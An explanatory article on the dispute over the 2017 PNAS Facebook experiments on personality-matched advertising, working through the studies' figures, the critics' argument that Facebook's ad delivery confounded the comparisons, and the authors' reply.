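# The dispute over the 2017 Facebook experiments on personality-targeted advertising

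## The 2017 experiments and what they claimed

In November 2017, Matz, Kosinski and two colleagues reported in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* that Facebook ads sold more when their words and pictures suited viewers' personalities. The study drew on three advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Six months later, Gordon, Johnson and Eckles (2018) objected in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* that users had not been randomly assigned to ads, so Facebook's own choice of viewers could explain some or all of the difference. Matz and colleagues defended their result in the same issue of PNAS, in *Reply to Eckles et al*.

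Psychological targeting means fitting a persuasive message to the inferred psychological traits of the group that receives it. In earlier laboratory work, people rated computer-generated advice as more credible when its tone matched their level of dominance, and they responded better to a mobile phone ad that suited their personality. Those studies were small and relied on questionnaires, which advertisers can't give to a million people before showing them an ad. Matz and colleagues wanted to know whether the effect would hold outside the laboratory, with traits guessed from online behaviour and real purchases as the outcome.

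### Traits, Likes and experiments

Many psychologists describe personality with five broad traits, and the 2017 experiments used two of them. Extraversion is the extent to which a person seeks company, excitement and stimulation. Extraverts are talkative and outgoing, while introverts are quiet and reserved. Openness to experience is the extent to which a person prefers novelty to convention. People high in openness tend to be curious and imaginative.

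Facebook let advertisers select an audience by Likes but not by personality trait. Users click Like on a page, such as one about a singer, a television series or a hobby, to show that they enjoy its subject. If fans of one series are on average more introverted than other users, an advertiser who selects those fans gets a somewhat introverted audience.

Showing that a matched ad *causes* more sales is harder than finding such an audience. Suppose a shop runs one ad in the week before Christmas and another in January. The first will probably sell more, perhaps only because of the season. Statisticians call this confounding, a difference between the compared groups, other than the treatment, that affects the outcome. Researchers usually guard against it with random assignment, in which chance alone determines who gets which treatment. In *Personally relevant online advertisements*, an experiment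 on visual attention, random assignment made the people who saw demographically targeted ads comparable with those who saw untargeted ones, on both known and unknown factors. A study has internal validity to the degree that its design shows that the treatment caused the measured difference.

Researchers can randomize which ad a person sees, but not whether that person is an introvert or an extravert. A test of matching needs to compare the ads among introverts and also among extraverts. An ad that is better overall will do better in both audiences, and an audience that is fonder of cosmetics will buy more whichever ad it sees. Neither pattern is evidence for matching, which requires an interaction effect, meaning that the effect of the ad depends on the audience.

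### How one Like placed a user in an audience

The trait scores came from myPersonality, a Facebook app that Stillwell had launched. Between 2007 and 2012, its users could take established personality questionnaires and get their results immediately, and many also gave the app access to their profiles. This gave the researchers both questionnaire scores and Likes for millions of users. For each Like, they averaged the scores of the users who had clicked it. The extraversion score of "Lady Gaga", for example, was the average extraversion of everyone in the sample who liked Lady Gaga, measured in standard deviations above or below the mean.

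For the first study, the researchers began with 65,536 Likes. They kept only those that had at least 400 followers in the data and whose followers were close to average (within 0.2 standard deviations) on the other four traits, so that an "extraverted" Like would not also be a neurotic one, for example. They then chose the Likes with the highest and lowest extraversion scores among those Facebook offered to advertisers as "interests" at the time. The extraverted Likes included "Making People Laugh" and "Slightly Stoopid", and the introverted ones included "Stargate" and "Computers". The manuscript gives the number of Likes per audience as ten in its main text and eight in its methods section.

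Finally, the researchers entered these Likes into the interest field of Facebook's advertising tool. The tool could combine interests only with OR, not AND, so a user who matched only "Stargate" was included in the introverted audience.

That is a thin basis for judging anyone's character. According to *The Science Behind Cambridge Analytica* (Andrews, 2018), Kosinski and Stillwell's earlier models needed ten Likes to judge a person's traits better than a coworker could, and 70 to do better than a close friend. The extraverted Likes averaged 0.54 standard deviations above the mean for extraversion, but the introverted ones averaged only 0.20 below it, so the "introverts" in the first study were only slightly less extraverted than the typical app user. The scores also came from users in the United States, while the first campaign ran in Britain.

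Matz and colleagues argued that because the sorting was crude, their results were a conservative estimate of what psychological targeting could do. This is fair if matching works, since every extravert in the introverted audience dilutes the measured effect. But the argument doesn't account for confounding, which can inflate a difference as easily as shrink it.

### The beauty campaign

Study 1 advertised a British online beauty retailer to women aged 18 to 40 for seven days. Professional designers made five ads for extraverts and five for introverts. One ad for extraverts showed women dancing, with the line "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)". One for introverts showed a woman alone at a mirror, with the line "Beauty doesn't have to shout". As a check, 16 postgraduate psychology students and 22 lay judges, all women, rated the ads, and both groups saw the intended difference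 very clearly.

The campaign showed each of two types of ad to the personality group it was designed for (congruent) and to the opposite group (incongruent). The matching effect is the difference in response between the congruent and incongruent conditions. The campaign reached 3,129,993 users and brought in 10,346 clicks and 390 purchases.

| Audience | Ad | People reached | Clicks | Purchases | Purchases per 100,000 reached | Cost per purchase |
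|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introverted | Introverted (congruent) | 762,197 | 2,637 | 121 | 15.9 | £7.80 |
| Introverted | Extraverted (incongruent) | 762,218 | 2,710 | 62 | 8.1 | £15.93 |
| Extraverted | Extraverted (congruent) | 814,308 | 2,573 | 117 | 14.4 | £8.32 |
| Extraverted | Introverted (incongruent) | 791,270 | 2,426 | 90 | 11.4 | £10.41 |

In total, the congruent ads led to 238 purchases and the incongruent ads to 152, from audiences of nearly equal size. Matz and colleagues reported this as an odds ratio of 1.54, with a 95% interval from 1.25 to 1.90. An odds ratio compares the odds of buying in two groups, and when buyers are this rare, it nearly equals the ratio of the purchase rates. The interval reflects uncertainty from chance variation in the counts, but not from confounding.

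The purchase rates behind that ratio are tiny. About 15 per 100,000 women shown a congruent ad made a purchase, compared with 10 per 100,000 shown an incongruent one. If the difference is causal, matching produced one extra sale for roughly every 19,000 women reached, or about 84 in the whole campaign. This could still matter to the retailer, because both kinds of ad cost the same to show. Among introverts, each sale cost about twice as much with an incongruent ad.

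The 1.54 is an average over two audiences. The interaction effect itself comes from taking each audience separately:

- Among introverts, the matching ad did (121 ÷ 762,197) ÷ (62 ÷ 762,218) ≈ 1.95 times as well as the other ad.
- Among extraverts, it did (117 ÷ 814,308) ÷ (90 ÷ 791,270) ≈ 1.26 times as well.

If one type of ad were better by the same factor in both audiences, one of these ratios would be the inverse of the other and their product would be 1. The product is about 2.46. Matz and colleagues used logistic regression, which works with the logarithm of the odds, and the natural logarithm of 2.46 is 0.90, the interaction coefficient they reported. The coefficient's standard error of 0.21 puts the 95% interval for the product at roughly 1.6 to 3.7, so chance is a poor explanation for the interaction as a whole.

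Chance could more plausibly explain the result among extraverts than the result as a whole. The extraverts' ratio was 1.26, but a standard calculation from the counts gives an interval of about 0.96 to 1.66, which includes 1, the value for no effect. Much of the overall result depends on one count, the 62 purchases by introverts who got the extraverted ad.

*Using Consumers' Digital Footprints for More Persuasive Mass Communication* (Matz and Kosinski, 2019) compares the same ad across the two audiences, giving ratios of 1.40 for the introverted ads and 1.77 for the extraverted ones. Apart from rounding, their product is the same as that of the ratios from comparing the two ads within each audience. However, the vertical axis of the paper's chart runs up to a conversion rate of 1.5%, about a hundred times the rates in the 2017 table.

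Matching ads to users' personalities had no measurable effect on clicks. The odds ratio was 1.0, with an interval from 0.96 to 1.04, and introverts clicked slightly more often on the ad meant for extraverts. The entire gap in sales therefore arose after the click, with about 4.6 purchases per 100 clicks on congruent ads and 3.0 per 100 on incongruent ones. This fits a little awkwardly with the idea that a well-matched picture and slogan persuade people to buy, since users see both before clicking. But two ads could draw equal numbers of clicks and still leave their visitors differently inclined to buy, so the result does not refute the idea.

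### The crossword app and the puzzle game

Study 2 repeated the design with openness in place of extraversion. The campaign advertised a crossword app for twelve days on Facebook, Instagram and Facebook's wider ad network, to users in the United States on a wireless connection. Likes such as "Philosophy" marked the high-openness audience, and Likes such as the game "Farm Town" marked the low-openness one. This time the two sets of Likes were almost equally far from the mean, at 0.59 standard deviations above and 0.50 below. There was one ad for each audience. The high-openness ad invited people to "unleash your creativity", and the low-openness ad invited them to "settle in with an all-time favorite".

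The campaign was much smaller than the first. It reached 84,176 people and drew 1,130 clicks and 500 installs. Users who got the ad matched to their personality were 1.38 times as likely to click (95% interval 1.22 to 1.56) and 1.31 times as likely to install the app (1.09 to 1.58). Unlike in the beauty campaign, matching affected clicks.

The install results differed by audience. In the low-openness audience, 0.96% of the people who got the matching ad installed the app, against 0.41% of those who got the other ad. In the high-openness audience, the matching ad did slightly worse, at 0.48% against 0.54%, a difference well within the range of chance. The interaction effect was still statistically significant because it measures how much the matching ad's advantage differs between audiences, and that advantage was large in one and about zero in the other. Matz and colleagues acknowledged that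 the low-openness audience drove the result. In other words, the "all-time favorite" ad did much better than its rival with the low-openness audience and no worse with the high-openness audience.

The groups also differed in size. The high-openness ad reached 29,277 people in the high-openness audience and 8,926 in the low-openness audience.

Study 3 instead used an audience that a games company already had for its bubble-shooter game, American women aged 35 and over who had connections on Facebook to similar games. The researchers looked up those games in the myPersonality data and found an average extraversion score of −0.25, which they described as highly introverted, though it is hardly lower than the −0.20 of the introverted Likes in Study 1. They then kept the company's picture and compared a standard text, which began "Ready? FIRE!" and promised intense action, with a tailored one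 that read "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?"

Over seven days the two versions reached 534,250 people and led to 1,837 installs. The odds ratio for the tailored text was 1.30 for clicks (1.22 to 1.40) and 1.15 for installs (1.05 to 1.27). The authors' manuscript gives two totals for clicks, 3,173 in the text and 3,367 in the table. The table's cells add up to 3,367 and reproduce the ratio of 1.30, so 3,173 is probably an error.

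Study 3 had only one audience, so it could not test whether the ad's effect depended on personality. Extraverts might have preferred the gentler text just as much, which would mean the company had simply found a better ad. Matz and colleagues anticipated this and pointed to supplementary evidence that general appeal was not the only cause, but the comparison itself cannot separate the two explanations. Study 3's tailoring was also the weakest of the three by the researchers' own check. Twenty-two students rated the new text as more introverted than the old one, but by a smaller margin than the judges had found between the earlier pairs of ads.

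### From the results to "mass persuasion"

Matz and colleagues drew a causal conclusion, writing that tailoring appeals to the psychological profiles of large groups "allowed us to influence their actual behaviors and choices". Their abstract put the gains at up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases. These were the best results from two different campaigns, the clicks from the crossword app and the purchases from the beauty retailer, and no campaign achieved both. Matz (2018), in *Just One Click Can Reveal Your Most Basic Motivations*, wrongly credited both gains to the beauty ads, although matching those ads to personality had no effect on clicks. The same error appears in the University of Cambridge's *What can we learn about you from just one click*, where the researchers also said, "Our findings show that psychological targeting works."

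Kosinski and Matz developed the research idea and designed the studies with Stillwell. Matz did the analysis, and Kosinski and Stillwell shared senior authorship. On 13 November 2017, in a tweet that Gizmodo reproduced, Kosinski announced that covert psychological micro-targeting could attract 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases. The claim reached a much larger audience the following spring, after the news that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained personal data on 87 million Facebook users. Kosinski, who had never worked for the firm, said publicly in April 2018 that the new research confirmed such targeting was "effective as a tool of digital mass persuasion". Andrews reported that Kosinski meant most of these studies as warnings.

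Stillwell was more guarded about politics. He wrote on Twitter in March 2018 that psychological micro-targeting was very unlikely to have influenced Donald Trump's election, though it might influence later ones. The ads in the experiments were for cosmetics and two phone games.

All these statements assume that the ads caused the difference in results. The researchers could not check this person by person because Facebook gave them only summary figures for each target group. They chose the audiences and the ads, but Facebook helped determine who in each audience saw each ad through delivery optimization, which shows an ad to the eligible users Facebook predicts will do what the advertiser wants.

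## Whether users were randomly assigned to the ads

Facebook's part in choosing the viewers is the basis of the objection that Gordon, Johnson and Eckles raised in their letter. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Matz and colleagues ran the ads as separate campaigns. Facebook does not divide users at random between separate campaigns, and the same person could see both types of ad.
2. Facebook showed each ad to the users it expected to meet the campaign's goal, which was a purchase in Study 1 and an installation in Studies 2 and 3.
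3. The people who saw one ad therefore differed from the people who saw the other, possibly in ways that affect buying.
4. So a difference in response between the two groups does not by itself show that the ad caused it.

What the critics found missing was random assignment of the ads within each audience.

The published figures for Study 1 fit the first premise. The reported total of users is exactly the sum of the four groups' reach, so a woman who saw both types of ad would count twice. The ads for extraverts also reached about 23,000 more of the extraverted users than the ads for introverts did, a gap about 18 times the standard deviation expected if a coin toss had assigned each user. Uneven reach does not bias the comparison if both groups contain the same kinds of people, but the second premise gives a reason to doubt that they did.

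In *Reply to Eckles et al.*, Matz and colleagues agreed that optimization algorithms could in general threaten the validity of field studies, but argued that the algorithms were unlikely to explain the results of their own experiments.

### How Facebook chose who saw an ad

An advertiser first defines who is eligible to see an ad, such as British women aged 18 to 40 with certain Likes. Many eligible users never see it. In one 2015 retail campaign on Facebook, the ad reached only a quarter of them.

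The platform also estimates how eligible users will respond. According to Ali and colleagues' *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), ad platforms build detailed profiles of users' interests and track how people react to different ads. They then steer later ads towards the users most likely to be interested, and towards others like them. The people who see an ad can therefore be a skewed subgroup of the audience the advertiser selected.

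Each time Facebook has a space to fill on a user's page, several ads compete for it in an auction. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2016) describes how this auction selects an ad's viewers. Advertisers usually bid more for people who are likely to buy, and Facebook prefers to show people ads that it expects them to enjoy. If one company bids heavily for men, other companies' ads are shown to a larger share of women, so a campaign can end up with an unusual mix of viewers that the advertiser did not choose.

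Facebook then uses the results to adjust who sees the ad. Suppose a campaign is open to women aged 18 to 55, and after a week those under 35 are the most likely to buy. Facebook will enter the ad in more auctions for younger women, so the ad's later viewers will increasingly resemble its earlier customers.

Facebook's optimization of ad delivery is useful to an advertiser who wants sales, but it confounds a researcher's comparison of two ads. Facebook optimizes the delivery of each ad separately, so the two ads go to different mixes of users. Marketing researchers call this divergent delivery.

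A made-up example shows how two equally persuasive ads could appear to differ. Suppose that 100 in every 100,000 keen shoppers will buy after seeing either ad, compared with 5 in every 100,000 other people. If keen shoppers make up 10% of the people who see the first ad and 8% of those who see the second, the first ad will bring in 14.5 purchases per 100,000 people and the second 12.6. The first ad seems to do 15% better, even though each group would have bought at the same rate after seeing the other ad. A 54% difference, like the one in Study 1, would require a much larger imbalance, with 10% keen shoppers in one group and less than 5% in the other.

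Learning from results probably had little effect on which users Facebook showed each ad in Study 1, because introverts who saw the ad for extraverts made only 62 purchases in seven days, or about nine a day. However, Facebook could also use its existing records of how users had responded to other ads.

### The age difference and the reply

Gordon, Johnson and Eckles found a sign of uneven delivery in the viewers' ages. In Study 1, the extraverted women who saw the congruent ads differed in age from those who saw the incongruent ads (P < 10⁻¹⁸). If chance alone had split these women into two groups, an age difference this large would occur less than once in a billion billion tries.

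Matz and colleagues replied that even trivial differences become statistically significant in samples of millions, and that the share of viewers in each age group differed by only 0.3% to 0.7%. They also added age and gender to their statistical models, which barely changed the estimates. The interaction coefficient went from 0.90 to 0.91 in Study 1 and stayed at 0.72 in Study 2.

The arithmetic supports them on age itself. With about 800,000 women in each group, a gap of 0.7 percentage points in an age band that holds half the audience would produce a P value just below 10⁻¹⁸. The P value is so small because the groups are huge, even though their ages are close. Such a gap could not affect sales much either. If women in one half of the age range bought twice as often as those in the other half, shifting 0.7% of the viewers between the halves would change the overall purchase rate by about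 0.5%.

A large sample makes a small difference more likely to be statistically significant only if something other than chance causes the difference. When chance alone assigns people to groups, about one comparison in twenty will have a P value below 0.05, whether the groups contain a thousand people or ten million. One of the randomized experiments that Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues studied had 25.5 million users, many more than Study 1. Both of its groups had an average age of 31.7 (P = 0.33), and both were 17.2% male (P = 0.71). The age gap in Study 1, though small, is therefore good evidence that something other than chance influenced which ad each woman saw.

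The statistical controls are a weaker defence than they seem. In Study 1, controlling for gender could not make a difference because the whole audience was female. Controlling for age removes the effect of age and of whatever varies with it, but not differences between women of the same age. Facebook was selecting people it predicted were ready to buy, whatever their age. In the made-up example, if the keen shoppers were the same ages as everyone else, adding age to the model would leave the estimate unchanged and still entirely wrong.

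So the controls are reassuring only if age and gender are good stand-ins for readiness to buy. The 2016 comparison tested this on 12 American ad campaigns that Facebook had run as lift tests, experiments that withhold an ad from randomly chosen users to measure its effect. Whenever the advertiser won an auction to reach one of these users, Facebook showed the runner-up's ad instead. Facebook also applied any change in its targeting rules both to these users and to those who could be shown the ad, so that optimization would not make the two groups differ.

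This gave the researchers a trustworthy measure of each ad's effect. They then set aside the randomly chosen control group and tried to estimate the same effect by comparing eligible users who had seen the ad with eligible users who had not, as an advertiser without such a group would have to.

In the 2015 retail campaign, the experiment showed that the ad had raised purchases by 77% among the people who saw it. The other methods gave very different answers:

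| Method | Estimated increase in purchases |
|---|---|
| Randomized experiment | 77% |
| Viewers against non-viewers, no controls | 416% |
| Matched on age and gender | 221% |
| Also matched on relationship status, number of friends, phone type and similar facts | 147% |
| Also matched on census data for the user's area | 154% |
| Also matched on a Facebook score that summarizes thousands of behaviours | 102% |

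Matching viewers with non-viewers of the same age and gender removed much of the error but left an estimate almost three times too high. Even without the ad, the viewers would have bought at a rate of 0.059%, nearly twice the 0.032% rate of the matched non-viewers. (The researchers rescaled both rates to keep the client's figures confidential, which does not affect their ratio.)

Eleven of the 12 campaigns measured purchases, and in ten of these the estimate from matching users on age and gender differed significantly from the experimental one. Matching on more variables did not reliably fix the error and sometimes overcorrected it. In one campaign the true effect was 6.9%, but matching on age and gender gave 73% and matching on everything available gave −12%. In an April 2018 draft, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues explained that the effects of ads tend to be small, so even a slight tendency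 for ads to reach likely buyers can severely bias an estimate. The published version of *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* covered 15 experiments, and the methods again often missed the true effect despite extensive data on users' demographics and behaviour.

The 2017 studies are unlikely to contain errors of several hundred per cent. The advertising researchers compared people who saw an ad with people who did not, some of whom had not logged in to Facebook during the campaign, whereas Matz and colleagues counted only people who had seen one ad or the other. The results for the 12 campaigns weaken the case for relying on age and gender to guard against bias, but they do not measure how biased Study 1 was.

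### How large a bias would be enough

Gordon, Johnson and Eckles also estimated that a bias of 25% would be enough to undermine the result of Study 1, compared with 9% for Study 2 and 5% for Study 3. A bias of 25% means that the people who saw the congruent ads would have bought 25% more often than the others even if everyone had seen the same ad.

These figures match the lower limits (1.25, 1.09 and 1.05) of the 95% intervals that Matz and colleagues reported for purchases and installs. Dividing an odds ratio by the bias corrects for it, at least when buyers are this rare. If the bias is as large as the lower limit, the corrected interval reaches 1 and the result is no longer statistically significant.

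That is a fairly low bar for the critics to set, because a result can lose statistical significance without the estimated effect falling to zero. With a 25% bias, the best estimate for Study 1 would still be 1.54 ÷ 1.25 ≈ 1.23, meaning that matching increased purchases by 23%. Removing the estimated effects altogether would require biases of 54%, 31% and 15%.

| Study and outcome | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Bias that makes the result non-significant | Bias that removes the whole estimate | Odds ratio after correcting for a 6% bias |
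|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, beauty purchases | 1.54 (1.25–1.90) | 25% | 54% | 1.45 (1.18–1.79) |
| 2, crossword installs | 1.31 (1.09–1.58) | 9% | 31% | 1.24 (1.03–1.49) |
| 3, puzzle-game installs | 1.15 (1.05–1.27) | 5% | 15% | 1.08 (0.99–1.20) |

The 6% in the last column comes from the critics' one example of how large such a bias can be in practice. Two of the 12 lift tests, one for a telecom company and one for a retailer, shared about 50 million users. Roughly 30 million of these were eligible for one company's ads but not the other's. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues used these 30 million users to imitate a common kind of test in which the control group sees an unrelated ad, often a public service announcement. The telecom ads served as the unrelated ad, and they compared purchases from the retailer between people who saw its ads and people who saw the telecom ads.

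In the proper experiment, the retailer's ads increased purchases among these users by 1.8%. The comparison with the telecom ads gave −4.2%, so a retailer who relied on it would have concluded that its ads were reducing purchases. The ratio of 1.018 to 0.958 is about 1.06, a bias of 6%, and the critics gave an interval of 2% to 11% for this bias.

This is a better guide to the 2017 studies than the comparisons between viewers and non-viewers, because both groups saw ads and Facebook had optimized each campaign separately. A bias of 6% is more than enough to make Study 3 non-significant. Study 2 would need a bias of 9%, which is well within the interval. Study 1 is much safer, since even a bias of 11% would leave it with an odds ratio of about 1.39 and an interval from 1.13 to 1.71.

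That is only one example, though, and the bias was smaller when the researchers reversed the roles of the same two campaigns. Using the retailer's ads as the control for the telecom company's, they estimated an effect of 11.6%, compared with a true effect of 12.1%.

It is also hard to say whether the 2017 ads should have had more bias or less. A telecom company and a retailer sell different things, so Facebook had good reason to look for different customers for each. The two types of beauty ad had the same product and goal, but Matz and colleagues designed them to appeal to different people. The bias could also have gone in either direction. In the retailer's case, it made a mildly effective ad look harmful, and in the 2017 studies it could have hidden part of a real matching effect.

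Gordon, Johnson and Eckles called the results "suggestive" and judged that the studies provided "limited new evidence" about psychological targeting, but they did not claim that it doesn't work. Their assessment seems right for Study 3 and reasonable for Study 2. It is somewhat harsh for Study 1 if the telecom and retail case is typical, but nobody knows whether it is.

The critics declared ties to Facebook. The company also employed two of the four researchers who wrote the 2016 comparison, although the other two, Gordon and Zettelmeyer, said they had no financial interest in Facebook and had received no payment from it for the research. In May 2018, soon after the Cambridge Analytica news, Facebook may well have welcomed doubts about how easily ads on its platform could manipulate people. But anyone can check the calculation of how much bias would be enough to account for the results against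 the intervals that Matz and colleagues published.

Matz and colleagues also had a defence that doesn't rely on age and gender. They argued that Facebook's selection could explain the results of Study 1 only if it had favoured the introverted ads among introverts and the extraverted ads among extraverts.

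## Whether ad delivery could produce the matching effect

This defence relies on the interaction effect. Suppose Facebook showed the introverted ads to keener shoppers in both audiences, raising those ads' sales by 30%. This would overstate the benefit of matching among introverts and understate it among extraverts. Removing the bias would lower the introverts' ratio of matched to mismatched sales in Study 1 from 1.95 to 1.50 and raise the extraverts' from 1.26 to 1.64, but the product of the two ratios, which measures the interaction, would still be 2.46. A bias that makes one audience buy more whichever ad it sees also cancels out, because each ratio compares two ads within one audience.

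Biased delivery can therefore create an interaction only by favouring different ads in different audiences. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues saw no reason to expect this unless the matching pairs were "naturally" performing better.

This is the strongest argument in the reply, but it slightly overstates what the critics need to show. Their explanation requires only that Facebook favoured the introverted ads more among introverts than among extraverts, not that it favoured the matching ad in both audiences. A bias of about 65% among introverts, with none among extraverts, would make the interaction in Study 1 non-significant.

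Study 3 lacks this protection because it had only one audience. Its two texts also reached different numbers of people, 324,770 for the standard text and 209,480 for the tailored one.

### How large a tilt it would take

An invented example shows what ad delivery would have to do to produce the matching effect. Suppose each audience contains frequent shoppers, who buy at a rate of 30 per 100,000, and occasional shoppers, who buy at a rate of 10 per 100,000. Neither group's rate depends on which ad they see, so matching has no persuasive effect.

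| Frequent shoppers among viewers of the matching ad | Frequent shoppers among viewers of the other ad | Purchases per 100,000, matching ad | Purchases per 100,000, other ad | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.00 |
| 61% | 39% | 22.2 | 17.8 | 1.25 |
| 71% | 29% | 24.2 | 15.8 | 1.53 |
| 82% | 18% | 26.4 | 13.6 | 1.94 |

A split of 71% to 29% in both audiences would produce almost all of the overall effect in Study 1. A split of 82% to 18% among introverts and 61% to 39% among extraverts would nearly reproduce the separate result for each audience.

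These are big tilts. The age groups in the real campaigns differed by only 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points, which seems to favour Matz and colleagues. But a small shift could still be enough, because purchases were so rare that a small group of regular customers could have made most of them. Suppose regular customers buy at a rate of 800 per 100,000 and everyone else at a rate of 2. If regular customers make up 1.7% of the people who see the matching ad and 1.0% of those who see the other, a difference of 0.7 percentage points, the two ads will bring in about 15.6 and 10.0 purchases per 100,000. Those rates are close to the real ones in Study 1.

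Nothing in the published data shows that Facebook found such a group. The shift is still large, since regular customers are 1.7 times as common among viewers of the matching ad as among viewers of the mismatched one. If the ads made no difference, some group of likely buyers would have to be at least 1.54 times as common among viewers of the matching ad, however often its members bought. The age differences were much smaller. Delivery could explain all of Study 1 only if Facebook sorted users far more strongly by readiness to buy than by age. That is possible, because Facebook was looking for buyers.

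### Braun and Schwartz's model

Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain more generally how divergent delivery distorts a comparison of two ads. They imagine an advertiser comparing a "Words" ad with a "Numbers" ad on an audience of "Poets" and "Quants." The advertiser cannot tell the two types apart, but the platform has enough information to treat them differently. Each ad's measured result is an average of the two types' responses, weighted by each type's share of that ad's viewers.

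In one of their examples, the Words ad works better in both groups. It raises the response by 12 among Poets and 31 among Quants, compared with 8 and 29 for the Numbers ad. If Quants make up 57% of the viewers of both ads, the overall increase is 23 for Words and 20 for Numbers. But if Quants make up 42% of the viewers of Words and 74% of the viewers of Numbers, the overall increase is 20 for Words and 24 for Numbers. Statisticians call this a Simpson's reversal. The advertiser sees only the overall figures, so it cannot detect the reversal.

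In Braun and Schwartz's simulations, uneven delivery did not distort the result when Poets and Quants responded alike. It also caused no distortion when each type preferred a different ad but both types responded equally often overall, because delivery then improved both ads' results by the same amount. The distortion was larger when one type was much more responsive than the other.

The model covers two ads in one audience, so it has to be applied separately to each audience in the 2017 experiments. Even if both comparisons are distorted, the interaction will be correct if the distortions cancel. They will cancel if Facebook gives one ad the same advantage in both audiences, but not if each audience has its own kind of Poets and Quants.

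Braun and Schwartz measure divergence by dividing the odds that a viewer of one ad is a Poet by the same odds for the other ad. A value of 1 means both ads have the same mix of viewers. The value is about 4 in the reversal example and would be about 6 for the 71% to 29% split in the invented example.

The visible differences in Braun and Schwartz's own field test were much smaller. In 2018 they showed 14 Facebook ads, most of them recruiting for the City of Detroit, to 96,150 people. Women were 52.2% of the viewers of ads for a job in the domestic violence unit and 47.4% of those who saw ads for patrol officers, a value of about 1.2. Braun and Schwartz argue that hidden traits matter more than gender because the algorithm relies on them more. This is plausible, but they could not measure those traits.

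### What could tilt delivery in opposite directions

Ad delivery could produce the matching effect by accident. Suppose that in the introverted audience, the ad with the woman at the mirror drew its first clicks mostly from women who liked "Computers", and those women happened to buy more cosmetics than fans of "Stargate". Facebook might then show that ad to more fans of "Computers". Among extraverts, the ad's early clicks would come from women with some other interest, who might buy fewer cosmetics. The ad could easily have an advantage in one audience and a disadvantage in the other without Facebook knowing anything about personality.

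Luck could have a similar effect. If the first few buyers happened to have something in common, Facebook might show the ad to more people like them, and the pattern could last for the rest of the week. However, Study 1 produced few purchases for Facebook to learn from.

Accidents like these are as likely to hide a matching effect as to create one. They would also have to be fairly large. In Study 1, an interaction as big as the measured one would be only borderline significant if, on top of ordinary sampling error, readiness to buy varied independently across the four groups with a standard deviation of about 20%. In Study 2, a standard deviation of about 15% would be enough. With a standard deviation of 20%, two groups would typically differ by about 28%, far more than the 6% bias in the critics' telecom and retail example.

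A more systematic bias could come from the auction, which favours ads that Facebook considers relevant to a user. If Facebook expected introverts to like the introverted ads, those ads could have won more auctions for shoppers whom other companies also wanted to reach. The mismatched ads would have gone to shoppers whom fewer companies wanted to reach. Matching ads would then sell more in both audiences, even if seeing them made nobody more likely to buy.

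Shoppers who attract many bids are expensive, so a bias of this kind should make matching ads cost more per person. Matz and colleagues published the cost per purchase or install and the number of people each ad reached, which is enough to calculate this:

| Study and audience | Matching ad, cost per 1,000 people | Other ad, cost per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1, introverted | £1.24 | £1.30 |
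| 1, extraverted | £1.20 | £1.18 |
| 2, low openness | $13.19 | $11.23 |
| 2, high openness | $10.95 | $9.45 |

In Study 1, matching ads cost slightly less among introverts and slightly more among extraverts, so there is no sign that Facebook showed them to people who were more likely to buy. In Study 2, matching ads cost 16% to 17% more in both audiences. Study 2 is also the campaign in which matching increased clicks, so Facebook had some reason to rate the matching ads as more relevant.

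The number of people reached in Study 2 is also suspicious. The matching ad reached about twice as many people as the other ad in the low-openness audience, but almost the same number in the high-openness audience. The researchers may have set different budgets, and a higher cost per person could mean that the same people saw the ad more often. The costs are therefore only weak evidence that biased delivery is a bigger worry for Study 2 than for Study 1.

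### Creating an effect or magnifying one

Matz and colleagues acknowledged that Facebook might favour the matching pairs if those pairs were already performing better. In that case matching would work, but the experiments could still overstate its effect.

Suppose one introverted woman in ten buys at a rate of 30 per 100,000 after seeing the introverted ad. The others buy at a rate of 10, as does everyone who sees the extraverted ad. With random assignment, the introverted ad would bring in 12 purchases per 100,000 people and the extraverted ad 10, an advantage of 20%. If Facebook identified the responsive women and made them 27% of the introverted ad's viewers, that ad would bring in 15.4 purchases per 100,000, an advantage of 54%.

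But optimization would not necessarily magnify the effect. The sorting by Likes was crude, so the introverted audience must have contained many extraverts, and Facebook could have directed the extraverted ad to them. Suppose the audience is 60% introverts and 40% extraverts, and women buy at a rate of 20 per 100,000 after seeing an ad that suits them and 10 per 100,000 after seeing one that doesn't. With random assignment, the introverted ad would bring in 16 purchases per 100,000 and the extraverted ad 14. If Facebook raised the share of well-suited viewers by 20 percentage points for each ad, those figures would rise to 18 and 16. The gap would stay the same, and the ratio would fall slightly, from 1.14 to 1.13.

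The interaction argument shows that Facebook could not have created the whole effect by favouring one ad or one audience throughout. It also makes it unlikely that accidents created the whole effect in Study 1, since they would have to be large and happen to favour matching. But delivery could still have magnified the effect, and may have played an important part.

An advertiser who plans to run the same ads on Facebook may not care whether delivery magnified the effect of matching, because the next campaign will benefit from the same delivery. But it matters to anyone who wants to know how strongly matching persuades people, because a real effect of 20% and a real effect of 54% could produce the same sales figures.

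Changing the delivery settings might help separate these possibilities. In a University of Chicago master's thesis, Zhang proposed comparing Facebook campaigns optimized for clicks with campaigns optimized for views. If the results differ, the algorithm is responsible for part of them. Similar results would be less informative because, according to Braun and Schwartz, asking Facebook to maximize reach does not guarantee that two ads will reach the same mix of viewers.

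### What repetition adds

Matz and colleagues also argued that the effect had recurred with different audiences and ads between 2014 and 2017. This is useful evidence that the effect was not an accident. If matching had no effect and accidents alone determined the direction of each result, all three studies would favour matching only one time in eight. It would be rarer still for the effects to be as large as those in Studies 1 and 2.

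Repetition is much less useful for ruling out a bias that all the campaigns shared. If Facebook tended to find better customers for ads it considered relevant, it could have done so in every campaign.

The results were also less consistent than the argument suggests. In Studies 1 and 2, the matching ad clearly did better only among introverts and people low in openness. One ad in each study may have been more appealing overall, which could have hidden a matching effect among extraverts and people high in openness.

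### The objection from Sharp, Danenberg and Bellman

Three marketing researchers, Sharp, Danenberg and Bellman, argued in PNAS that an ad aimed at the wrong personality was a weak comparison. They also criticized the click results and the quality of the ads. These objections would apply even if Facebook had assigned every user at random.

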